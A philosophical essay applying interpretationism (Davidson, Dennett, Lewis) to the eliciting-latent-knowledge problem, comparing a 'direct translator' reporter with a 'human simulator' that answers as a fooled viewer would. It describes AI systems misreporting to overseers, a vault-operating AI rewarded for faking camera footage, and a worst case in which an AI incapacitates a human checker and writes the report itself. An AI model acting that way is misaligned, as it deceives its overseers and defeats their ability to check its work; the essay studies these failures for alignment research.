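# Interpretationism and whether behaviorally identical AI reporters differ in content

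## What are the two AI reporters, and what is interpretationism?

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to believe something, want something, or mean something by one's words. An interpretationist holds that a person, an animal or a machine has a certain belief when the best overall interpretation of it includes that belief. Nothing more is required, not even an internal sentence or symbol with that meaning. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the best-known versions from the 1970s on. A problem from AI safety research is a good test of the view because it involves two machines that can give the same answers while seeming to report on different things.

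### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators, the moving parts that carry out commands. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so they build an AI to operate them.

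The core of this AI is the predictor. It predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could perform. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. The developers train another model to imitate those judgments, and the system then searches for an action sequence whose predicted video would get a good rating.

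Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The people who rate the video see nothing else, so they rate it exactly as they would if the diamond were safe. Their ratings therefore give the search no basis for selecting plans that keep the diamond over plans that only keep it visible on video. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

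But the predictor seems to have the missing information. It correctly predicted what the camera would show after the tampering, which it could hardly have done without taking the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the tampering, putting the word in quotation marks. To get this information, they add a second part to the predictor, the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

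### Two ways of arriving at an answer

How the reporter answers depends on how the predictor works, and Christiano and colleagues pick a simple case. Their predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. Some variables describe large-scale facts ("Is the diamond in the room?") and others describe small details ("What is the voltage on this wire?"). The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes how probable the various values of everything else are, and uses the result to predict the rest of the video. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of those variables must represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues grant that a real system would be far messier, but they argue that a training method should at least work in a case this simple.

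They assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

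One possible reporter is the direct translator. It searches the predictor's positions for the diamond, checks which of the human options covers that spot, and sets the human variable to match. Then it answers the question from the human variables, as a person would. If the predictor's model has the diamond in a robber's pack, the direct translator answers "No", however good the video looks.

The human simulator takes much less from the predictor: the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the predicted rest of the video. It uses a copy of human reasoning to work out what a person who saw these would conclude. That person would see a diamond on a pedestal and nothing suspicious, so the human simulator answers "Yes". Christiano and colleagues describe it as filling in what the human would believe, rather than what the human should believe, as the direct translator does.

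Here is how each reporter answers "Is the diamond in the room?" in four simple cases, assuming that the predictor has the facts right:

| What happens | What the viewer can tell | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the lens | Something is wrong, and it is gone | No | No |
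| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Nothing is wrong | No | Yes |

Only the last row separates them, and that is the row for which people cannot supply a correct answer from what they see.

### Why training does not choose between them

To train a reporter, the developers collect situations, ask a question about each, and record a person's answer as the label. They then adjust the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. They usually do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the loss fastest. The labels are trustworthy only where people can tell what happened, so the training situations come from a weak AI operating the vault, whose attempts at tampering, if any, are obvious.

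A little notation makes the trouble exact. Call the training cases x₁ to xₙ, each one a situation together with a question. Write h(x) for the human label and r(x) for the reporter's answer, and let ℓ be the penalty for a mismatch, which is zero when the two agree. Then

L(r) = (1/n) × [ℓ(r(x₁), h(x₁)) + … + ℓ(r(xₙ), h(xₙ))].

This formula depends on a reporter's answers, not on how the reporter reached them. If every label is correct, the human simulator matches them all because it computes what the human would say. The direct translator also matches them all, provided that the predictor is right about these easy cases. Both losses are then zero, so the formula gives no basis for favoring either reporter.

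If anything, realistic conditions favor the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Suppose a person misses a theft and labels the case "Yes". The human simulator makes the same mistake and is not penalized, while the direct translator answers "No" and is penalized. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because they see several promising ways to reduce them, such as penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong. Even without labeling errors, the two reporters would still tie. Which one training produces would then depend on what kinds of solution the learning method favors among equally good ones, and Christiano and colleagues say the outcome is not obvious.

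The difference between the reporters appears off distribution (in situations unlike those in the training data). A stronger AI running the vault can find plans that would fool any human viewer. If the vault's owners rely on the human simulator, they are again rewarding the AI for fooling the camera. Two reporters might also keep agreeing far beyond the training data, perhaps even on every possible input, and the extent of their agreement matters a good deal to the philosophy.

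Both reporters draw on the same predictor, so the predictor "knows" the same things about the diamond in both cases. An honest reporter must therefore differ from a dishonest one in how its answers relate to that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they give informal signs of it. One sign is that a feature of the AI's computation reliably correlates with the fact in question, and that this correlation helps the AI achieve a lower loss. They leave cases that the signs do not settle to human judgment. This is reasonable for a research program that looks for blatant failures, but it leaves open what makes it true that a machine believes one thing and says another.

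### Belief, desire and content

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Eric Schwitzgebel describes it as, roughly, the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. It need not involve conviction or reflection. Someone can believe all morning that there is a coffee mug on the desk without thinking about it.

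The content of a belief or statement is what has to be the case for it to be true. "Snow is white" and its German translation have the same content. Different attitudes can also have the same content. For example, the owner may believe that the diamond is in the vault, and the thief may fear that it is. A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be the case. If the diamond is not safe, I am mistaken if I believe that it is, but not if I merely want it to be.

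A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even if it stays in a dry jar forever. In the same sense, a reporter can be disposed to give a particular answer to a question that nobody ever asks it.

What, then, is it to have a belief? Most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, playing the right part in one's thinking. On a version that Jerry Fodor defended, the representations are sentences in an inner language of thought, somewhat as a robot might store a line of code meaning that water is H₂O and call it up when someone asks about water. Fred Dretske looked instead to inner systems whose function is to keep track of some feature of the world. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny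 magnets that steer them, in the northern hemisphere, down toward water with less oxygen, and the magnets represent the direction of that water because guiding the bacteria there is their function. (Dretske did not think that this was enough for the bacteria to have beliefs.)

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares the view that beliefs are inner states to the way we think about viral infections. Either the virus is in your body or it is not, and an observer who goes by your symptoms is making an educated guess about whether you have it. Similarly, on this view, if you believe that there is milk in the fridge, your brain must be in some particular state, and a good enough brain science could find that state even if you refused to talk. Someone who holds this view could look for the difference between the two reporters by finding the state inside the machine that stands for the diamond's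 location and checking whether the answers come from it. They would first need a theory of what makes an inner state stand for the diamond.

### The interpretationist alternative

Schwitzgebel illustrates the rival picture with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody has any idea what goes on inside Rudolfo's head, but it still seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. If you agree, you may suspect that the pattern of what Rudolfo does and would do is what matters, and that inner representations matter only so far as they produce it.

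Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers, and how easily one can draw predictions from it. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because our only evidence of when an apple wants this is that it falls. "She wants coffee and thinks the café sells it" is a good one because it lets us predict that she will stop after a few cups and may be back tomorrow, which no one could work out from the physics of her body in any reasonable time.

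Such explanations have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. A person who likes getting wet may share the belief and leave the umbrella at home. Interpreting behavior therefore means attributing a whole set of attitudes, and the "best interpretation" is the best such set.

The three philosophers set up the task of interpretation differently. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language and has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes from behavior and surroundings. The interpreter relies on the principle of charity, which says to attribute true and reasonable beliefs to the subject, other things equal. Dennett starts from prediction. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat something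 as a rational agent and predict what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. For Dennett, having a belief consists in being a system whose most predictive interpretation of this kind includes that belief. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we have all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Those facts cover every material part of Karl, so Lewis's interpreter starts with much more than outward behavior.

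Lewis's question about Karl is "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he uses the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize it. He rules out reading this as advice on how to find out what others think. Interpretationists think that belief is more like winning a football match than like having measles. Spots are evidence of measles, which the doctor infers from them. A team's higher score at the final whistle is what winning consists in, not evidence of some further fact.

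Under interpretationism, people can still be wrong about whether something has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules. Someone who talked to it for an hour might sincerely say that beliefs best explained its replies. That person would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table explains its replies more accurately and also predicts its blunders. Dennett accepts the word "interpretationism" only grudgingly for a similar reason. He argues that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance toward a thing, but how well the stance would work is an objective fact about the thing.

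Nor does the view have to be behaviorism, the doctrine that facts about the mind are nothing over and above facts about outward behavior. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, considers a human body that behaves perfectly normally but turns out to be a hollow shell under remote control from Mars. If that discovery ought to change our verdict about whether the body has beliefs, Byrne suggests, we can simply tell the ideal interpreter about it. Facts of this sort, about a system's internal computation and not settled by its inputs and outputs, are mechanism facts. Byrne adds that Davidson and Dennett both think the interpreter has no need to open up the head. (Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist at all, because he reserves the term for views in which an ideal interpreter's judgment is an essential part of the account. On the broader usage, where the question is what fixes content, Lewis belongs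 with the other two.)

People who study current AI models often don't commit to either picture. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act. A representationalist has to study the internal representations, while a strict behavior-first interpretationist needs them only as clues about what the model would do.

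Two interpretations may conflict and yet be equally good, with no further fact to make either one correct. This is called indeterminacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* begins with W. V. Quine's work on translation, where the idea originated. Davidson and Dennett both accept that indeterminacy sometimes occurs, and they would say that when it does, there may be no answer to whether the subject "really" has the disputed belief.

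The two reporters look like a natural test case for interpretationism. We distinguished them by their internal workings. One maps the predictor's model into human terms, and the other simulates a person watching a video. Someone who thinks an interpreter need not look inside a system cannot start from that description. In the training cases, such an interpreter has only two systems that answer "Yes" when the diamond is there and "No" when it is gone. We can read those answers equally well as statements about the diamond or as statements about what a human viewer would say. The choice matters because, after a perfectly hidden theft, the human simulator's "Yes" is false if it is about the diamond and true if it is about the viewer. If behavior fixes content, and the two reporters behave alike, what could make one of them honest about the world and the other not?

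## In what senses can the two reporters behave identically?

In the puzzle, we assumed that the two reporters behave alike. In the vault, they are sure to do so only on the training data, but their agreement could extend further. We can use some notation to describe how far.

### When the answers coincide

Keep one question fixed, "Is the diamond in the room?", so that an input x is just a situation: the first part of the video and a sequence of actions. The predictor turns x into an internal state z(x), which holds its account of what is going on. From that state it computes o(z), the predicted rest of the video. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues make z a list of numbers and give the reporter only a question and z. A reporter that uses the predicted video therefore has to compute it from z. (They draw z at random from a probability distribution. Supposing that the predictor settles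 on one state for each input keeps the formula short.)

Write T(z) for the direct translator's answer. Write q for human inference, the procedure that leads from a video to the answer a person would give after watching it. The human simulator's answer is then q(o(z)). People also get to see the list of actions, but in the hard cases they cannot follow it, so the formula leaves it out. The two reporters match on a set of inputs exactly when

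T(z(x)) = q(o(z(x))) for every x in the set.

The right-hand side depends on z only through the video. If two inputs lead to the same predicted video, the human simulator must give the same answer for both, even if they differ in other ways. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), gives an example in which one input has a safe diamond and the other has a stolen diamond that a hacked camera still shows in place. The reporters cannot match on any set that contains both inputs. For them to match, the video must be enough to determine where the diamond is, and people must draw the correct conclusion from it.

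*Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, a forerunner of the ARC report, notes that the human simulator spreads its probability more widely than the direct translator, because it allows for every situation that fits the video. Suppose nobody has touched the diamond, and the predictor is 99.9% sure of this while a careful viewer would be 97% sure. The reporters then disagree if they answer with probabilities, but agree if they answer "Yes" or "No". Because the equation holds less often when answers are on a finer scale, the vault examples below use only "Yes" and "No".

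### Training match, actual match and total match

A simplified example has a vault with exactly 1,000 possible inputs and a predictor that is right about all of them. In 900 cases, nobody touches the diamond. In 60, a thief takes it and tampers with the camera in a way that viewers notice. In the other 40, a thief takes it and hides the tampering perfectly. The third column of the table describes an altered vault, discussed below.

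| Kind of case | Original vault | Vault where tampering always shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 900 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| Visible tampering | 60 | 100 | No | No |
| Hidden tampering | 40 | 0 | No | Yes |

In the original vault the reporters agree on 960 cases and differ on 40.

A training match means that two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, whatever they do beyond it. If the developers pick 200 training cases from the 960 that people can judge, both reporters get every one right. Their first disagreement may still be on a case very close to the training data. The Alignment Research Center imagines a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. On the tenth attempt it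 goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can tell. The direct translator treats the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, but the human simulator answers "No" nine times and then "Yes". If the training data held only the first nine attempts, the reporters would match on all of it and disagree on the tenth.

Two reporters have an actual match if they give the same answers in every situation that ever occurs, though not in every possible one. Suppose the simplified vault faces one case a day, drawn at random from the 1,000, with repeats allowed. If the owners close the vault after 50 days, the chance that no hidden theft has occurred, and so that the reporters have always given the same answers, is 0.96^50, or about 13%. Over a year, the chance is less than one in a million. Even reporters that matched for all 50 days would have had different dispositions throughout,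 because they would have answered differently if a hidden theft had occurred. An actual match can therefore depend on luck and on when the owners close the vault. It is probably less likely in a realistic vault, because a strong AI searches for plans whose videos look good, and faking a video may be easier than stopping a skilled thief.

A total match requires the same answer to every possible input. The reporters in the original vault don't have one, because their answers differ on the 40 hidden thefts. But suppose the builders put a scale under the pedestal, display its reading in the video, and somehow make it impossible for anyone to interfere with the scale or its display. The video then shows every theft, including the 40 that were hidden, as in the third column. The equation now holds for all 1,000 inputs, even though the reporters still work in different ways. Whether two reporters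 have a total match therefore depends on the sensors and the predictor as well as on the reporters.

"Every possible input" is a demanding condition because it includes footage and action sequences that could never come from this vault but that someone could still feed into the predictor. Real sensors are unlikely to be good enough. Christiano and colleagues count even a person who walks into the vault to check as another sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates that person and writes the report itself.

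Simulating a better-informed viewer would also bring the reporters closer together. In one example, people try to follow the list of actions, and the camera software has a hundred flaws a person could think of. Someone operating the vault exploits flaw 9. A viewer thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that checked for all hundred flaws would catch the tampering while still reasoning entirely within the human picture of the world. This removes some disagreements between the reporters, but not those that arise when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

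### A world where every term is exact

The vault example is quite vague. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise general account of what the direct translator should compute, or even of why a suitable translation should exist. They argue that research can start from cases where the correct translation is clear, and they work through one such case in the Game of Life.

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. In the example, this grid is all of reality.

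The people in the example know nothing about cells. They see only the total number of live cells in large areas, and they explain the changing totals by supposing various kinds of object exist. "Active" objects grow and shrink at random, "Stable" ones stay still, and there are five more specific kinds labeled A to E. An object of type D, for instance, has size 5 and moves diagonally. It is in fact a pattern of five live cells, usually called a glider.

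The predictor has learned the real rules. It begins with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys them. It deletes the histories that do not fit the totals seen so far and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add to one. The result is its internal state z, which gives each remaining history w a probability z(w). To predict, it picks a history at random according to these probabilities and reads off the totals, o(w).

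Every question has the form "What is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for the object, goes through the histories, and adds up the probabilities of those that have the pattern at the right place and time:

T(z) = sum over all w of z(w) × [1 if w contains the pattern there and then, otherwise 0].

The human simulator also goes through the histories, but from each one it takes only the totals. It then reasons as a person would. It starts from the human probabilities for different histories of objects, deletes those that do not fit the totals, and scales up the rest. Write h(o(w)) for the probability that a person would end up giving to the object's being there. The human simulator averages these:

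q(o(z)) = sum over all w of z(w) × h(o(w)).

(The published pseudocode for human inference starts from the predictor's initial probabilities. This is evidently a slip, since the code also defines a set of human ones and never uses it.)

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, contains a close counterpart to hidden tampering. People there see only the total number of live cells in each square of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells. They distinguish "still life", which does not change, from "soup", which keeps changing. The post imagines a soup that regulates its own live-cell count to look like still life.

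Suppose the predictor gives 70% to a history in which a certain region is still life and 30% to one in which it is self-regulating soup. Both histories produce the same steady totals, and a person who saw those totals would be 99% sure that the region was still life. When asked how probable still life is, the direct translator answers 0.70 and the human simulator answers 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.99. The predictor's probabilities don't affect the human simulator's answer, because h is the same for both histories. If the predictor gave soup 100%, the direct translator would answer 0 and the human simulator would still answer 0.99.

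The two formulas can also be made to agree for every z, even when the answers are probabilities. Let each total cover a single cell, so that people see the entire grid, and suppose they have learned exactly which patterns make up which objects. They can then no longer mistake soup for a still life, so h(o(w)) is 1 when the pattern is there and 0 when it is not. The programs still differ, because one checks the cells for a pattern, while the other searches through histories of objects for those that fit what a person would see.

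The example leaves out a risk that matters in the vault, that something could break a sensor or harm a person. The observers are outside the grid, so nothing in it can do either, and they can be misled only by certain arrangements of the cells.

### The reporter alone, or the whole system?

So far "behavior" has meant the reporters' answers. An interpreter first has to decide which system to interpret, and that decision affects what counts as behavior.

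One option is to consider the behavior of the reporter alone, which takes a list of numbers, z, as input and outputs an answer. An interpreter who knew nothing about where the numbers came from could learn from this behavior only that some lists lead to "Yes" and others to "No", and nothing about diamonds or viewers. To connect the numbers with the vault, the interpreter would have to find out how the predictor produces them.

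The other candidate is the predictor and reporter together, which is the system Christiano and colleagues have in mind when they state the problem formally. They describe one model that keeps all its original outputs and can also answer a question after producing them, and they ask what that model knows. Its behavior therefore includes its predictions, and also its plans if we include the search that chooses them.

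Suppose the system contains the human simulator, and a thief has taken the diamond and left a screen in front of the camera. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the system answers "Yes". We then give the predictor a slightly different plan that ends with a robot arm pulling down whatever is in front of the lens. The predicted video now shows the screen coming away and an empty pedestal behind it. Someone who thought the diamond was still there would not expect an empty pedestal. The mismatch between the answer and the prediction is good evidence that the system has the theft in its model, and we can find the mismatch without examining any internal computation. Christiano and colleagues similarly say that a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not happen.

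Whether a match is total can depend on whether we interpret the whole system or the reporter alone. In the vault with the protected scale, no input ever leads the predictor to a state in which the diamond is gone and the video looks normal, so the two whole systems would match totally. But if we interpret the reporter alone, any list of numbers is a possible input, including the list for that state. Given that list, the direct translator would answer "No" and the human simulator "Yes", so the match between the two reporters would not be total.

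Counting the predictions as behavior does not distinguish the two whole systems, because both contain the same predictor. Counting the plans they carry out may help. If the owners reject any plan for which the reporter says that the diamond is gone, the system with the human simulator will carry out some plans that the other system would have blocked. But this happens only when the reporters' answers differ, so it cannot happen under a total match. The predictions might still support one reading of the answers that both systems give, such as the reading that "Yes" is about the diamond.

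A similar choice arises with chatbots. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers whether a user is talking to an abstract model, a particular piece of running hardware, or a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and argues for the last. On that view, a conversational partner's behavior does not include what the same model tells other users. Two partners could therefore say all the same things even though the models behind them had already disagreed in other conversations.

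In the original vault problem, the two reporters match only on the training data. Even before anyone asks about a perfectly hidden theft, one is disposed to answer "No" and the other "Yes". An interpretationist who counts dispositions can use this difference without looking inside either machine. If only past answers count, the reporters don't differ until the first hidden theft. A total match between the whole systems is harder for anyone who thinks that behavior fixes content, because the systems would give the same answers, predictions and plans on every input.

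## What does Dennett's intentional stance say about the two reporters?

Of the three philosophers, Dennett gives the most explicit instructions for attributing beliefs based on behavior. We can apply them to the original vault to see what the reporters' different dispositions imply about their beliefs.

### Three ways to predict the vault

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. We take the design stance when we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer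 work as designed, and we have to go back to physics. We take the intentional stance when we predict what the thing will do from its beliefs and desires.

We first described the reporters from the design stance, by how their programs work. To apply Dennett's theory, we need to ask whether they also look different from the intentional stance, when we know nothing about the programs and have to predict the answers from beliefs and desires.

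Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the beliefs that the system ought to have. In practice, these are the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation of how the system came to hold it. A man may believe a falsehood because Jones told him so, but then he must also have true beliefs, such as that Jones said it and is no fool. We also attribute the desires that the system ought to have. For people, we start with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and add desires for whatever they think will help them get these. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower the standard where the system falls short.

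After a hidden theft, these rules imply that the whole system, predictor and reporter together, ought to believe that the diamond is gone. The predictor has the evidence of tampering, and the diamond's location matters to a system that guards it. Dennett notes that we have little patience with someone who watched a gun being loaded and later says he didn't know it was loaded. By the same reasoning, a system that correctly predicts the footage after the tampering can't plead ignorance when it answers that the diamond is in the room.

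But this verdict depends on what we take the system's interests to be. The owners wanted a truthful reporter, but the training rewarded answers that matched human labels. If the system's interest is in matching labels, the relevant truth is what a viewer would say. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes Dennett as holding that a machine has beliefs and desires only because of what its owners want it for. On that principle, both reporters' answers are about the diamond, and the human simulator is a bad instrument. Bennett disagrees. He thinks an animal's beliefs depend on how it does or would behave in actual and possible environments, and that we need no facts about its origins. His view seems better for the vault, where the worry is that the owners may not have got what they wanted.

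Dennett's main thesis is that any system whose behavior we can predict "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He excludes the lectern in his lecture room because treating it as a believer gives us no predictions that we did not already have. We could say that it believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The reporters do better than the lectern, since someone who treats a reporter as well informed and truthful can predict a great many of its answers.

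### Is a reporter rich enough to have beliefs about diamonds?

A system can pass that test and still have beliefs with very little content. Dennett's example is a thermostat. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so it is too generous to say it believes that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can only attribute to it something like "the A is too F".

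Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. We let it choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and leaves fewer environments in which the whole device would still work. It could no longer run a train, for example. Eventually only one reading of its states is practically possible, although Dennett thinks that others always remain possible in principle. At that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He sees the change from the thermostat to us as a gradual increase in connections to the world, with no single moment at which belief begins.

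By this standard, a reporter that answers one yes-or-no question is about as poor as the original thermostat. It receives a list of numbers and produces one of two words. With a suitable converter, it could be attached to a predictor that models an aquarium, and it would then answer "Yes" when a fish was present. Bennett would be stricter, since his "unity condition" lets us explain behavior by beliefs and desires only if they bring together cases that no simpler description covers. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule explains the behavior without mentioning thoughts. A human simulator that handles a single question might come close to this. If one feature of the predicted picture always went with "Yes", Bennett would not credit the simulator with any beliefs.

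Christiano and colleagues have in mind a more capable reporter that answers all sorts of questions in ordinary language. Its answers about the diamond have to fit its answers about the thief, the door and the screen in front of the camera. Nobody could move such a reporter to an aquarium without rebuilding it. The whole system is richer still, because it also predicts footage and operates the vault.

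Dennett attributes beliefs and desires together, but it is not obvious what a reporter that only answers questions wants. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's essay was published, the computer scientist John McCarthy doubted that beliefs always require goals. He guessed that it would be reasonable to attribute much less complete sets of attitudes, and suspected Dennett of asking for too much in order to win over behaviorists. If McCarthy is right, a reporter could have beliefs about the vault without wanting anything.

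Richness rules out trains, tanks and aquariums, but it does less to separate the two readings we care about, because the diamond and the viewer's opinion of it belong to the same environment. McCarthy's longer paper, *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), compares attributing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We can't prove that a solution is unique, but we almost never find two unless the text is very short. Dennett borrows the comparison and says that a longer text makes it less likely that two systematically *unrelated* solutions will fit. Our two readings are closely related, because viewers are usually right about the diamond. However many answers we add about easy cases, where the viewer is right, both readings will still fit.

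Bennett's example of a monkey's alarm call shows what kind of case can distinguish the two reporters. The monkey may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or only to climb a tree. To support the attribution about belief, we need occasions when the call would not send them up a tree but would still lead them to act as if a leopard were near. Hidden thefts are the corresponding cases for the reporters, because only the direct translator's answer changes. Dennett's argument distinguishes the reporters in the same way, since a system with rich enough beliefs about something responds when that thing changes.

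### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact way to compare readings. He prints six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, which produces five black bars. It then added random noise, more to some pictures than to others.

Suppose we want to send one of these pictures to someone. We could list every dot as black or white, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. Or we could state the rule for the bars and list the dots that break it. If k of n dots are exceptions, there are "n choose k" possible sets of exceptions, and specifying the right one takes log₂(n choose k) bits. For nine wrong dots out of 900, this is about 70 bits, so the rule with its exceptions is much shorter than the bit map. In the noisiest picture, the rule with its exceptions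 is no shorter than the bit map, and the pattern of bars is no longer there.

Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He adds that naming a picture "F" and sending the letter doesn't count as a shorter description, because a general system would need a name for every possible picture, and the names would be as long as the bit maps.

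We can do the same with the vault of 1,000 cases, 40 of which are hidden thefts. Suppose the receiver already knows every situation, including where the diamond is and what the video shows, and we only have to send the reporter's answers. One by one, they take 1,000 bits. Here are the exceptions we would have to list if we used a rule instead:

| Rule | Human simulator, all 1,000 cases | Direct translator, all 1,000 cases | Either reporter, the 960 shared cases |
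|---|---|---|---|
| "It answers truthfully" | 40 exceptions, about 238 bits | None | None |
| "It says what a human would" | None | 40 exceptions, about 238 bits | None |

The figure of 238 bits is log₂(1,000 choose 40). The description must also include the rule itself. For the human simulator, "it says what a human would" gives the shorter description if it takes less than 238 bits more to state than "it answers truthfully" does. If it takes 50 bits more, the whole description is still 188 bits shorter. For the direct translator, "it answers truthfully" has the 238-bit advantage instead. So the two reporters have different best descriptions, and we can find the difference without looking at their programs. On the 960 shared cases, neither rule has exceptions, so the rule that is shorter to state gives the best description of both reporters.

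The number of bits needed to state a rule depends on what the receiver already knows. A person can work out what a human would say by watching the video, so the rule can be stated to a person in few bits. For a receiver who knew nothing about people, we would have to spell out human reasoning, which would take far more than 238 bits, and we might also have to spell out what a diamond is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) suggests turning Dennett's stance into a principle for choosing frames of reference by their predictive or explanatory power, but such a principle would still have to settle how many bits to count for each frame. The problem matters less as the number of cases grows. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the exceptions take about 2,400 bits, while the number needed to state the rules stays the same.

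"It answers truthfully" is a real pattern in the human simulator's answers, as long as the rule and its exceptions together take fewer than 1,000 bits. Dennett would expect this. He imagines Jones, who bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who bets on a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both get rich. Which pattern to prefer depends partly on how hard it is to use and how dangerous the errors are. Someone who bets that the human simulator tells the truth will win 96% of the time, but all the losing bets are about thefts, and they cover 40 of the 100 thefts in the vault.

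The exceptions also follow a pattern, so we could replace the whole list with "except when the tampering is hidden", which probably takes much less than 238 bits. The amended rule predicts exactly the same answers as "it says what a human would". The two descriptions then differ only in whether the 40 answers are errors. Dennett mentions a similar case in a footnote, where two observers agree on everything a machine will do but interpret it as different Turing machines (simple abstract computers). Each thinks the machine sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which Turing machine it really is.

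The bit count therefore shows what the answers follow, but not necessarily what they mean. The human simulator's answers follow the viewer's opinion, but its "Yes" after a hidden theft could be either a false statement about the diamond or a true one about what the viewer thinks.

Even if the human simulator's "Yes" is false, it need not be a deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps trying this on an owner who is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. The human simulator, as described, would say "Yes" however its owners reacted, so attributing a desire to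 fool them would not improve our predictions. Smith and colleagues warn that the facts may not always determine which beliefs and goals to attribute to current language models.

### Two good readings and no deeper fact

Dennett thinks indeterminacy can go further than this. Two interpretations may disagree even about what a person will do, with no deeper fact making either one correct. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman, Ella. Their accounts of her mostly agree, and both predict her behavior well, but they sometimes bet differently. Each wins some of the time, and neither can find anything in the other's wins that would improve his own account. Brown may even predict that Ella will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, Jones can attribute his own error to noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts that she will order the lobster.

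Dennett contrasts this with Davidson's view of indeterminacy, on which two interpretations are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to describe the same temperature. On Dennett's view, one interpreter can lose money betting against another, which couldn't happen if they were only using different scales.

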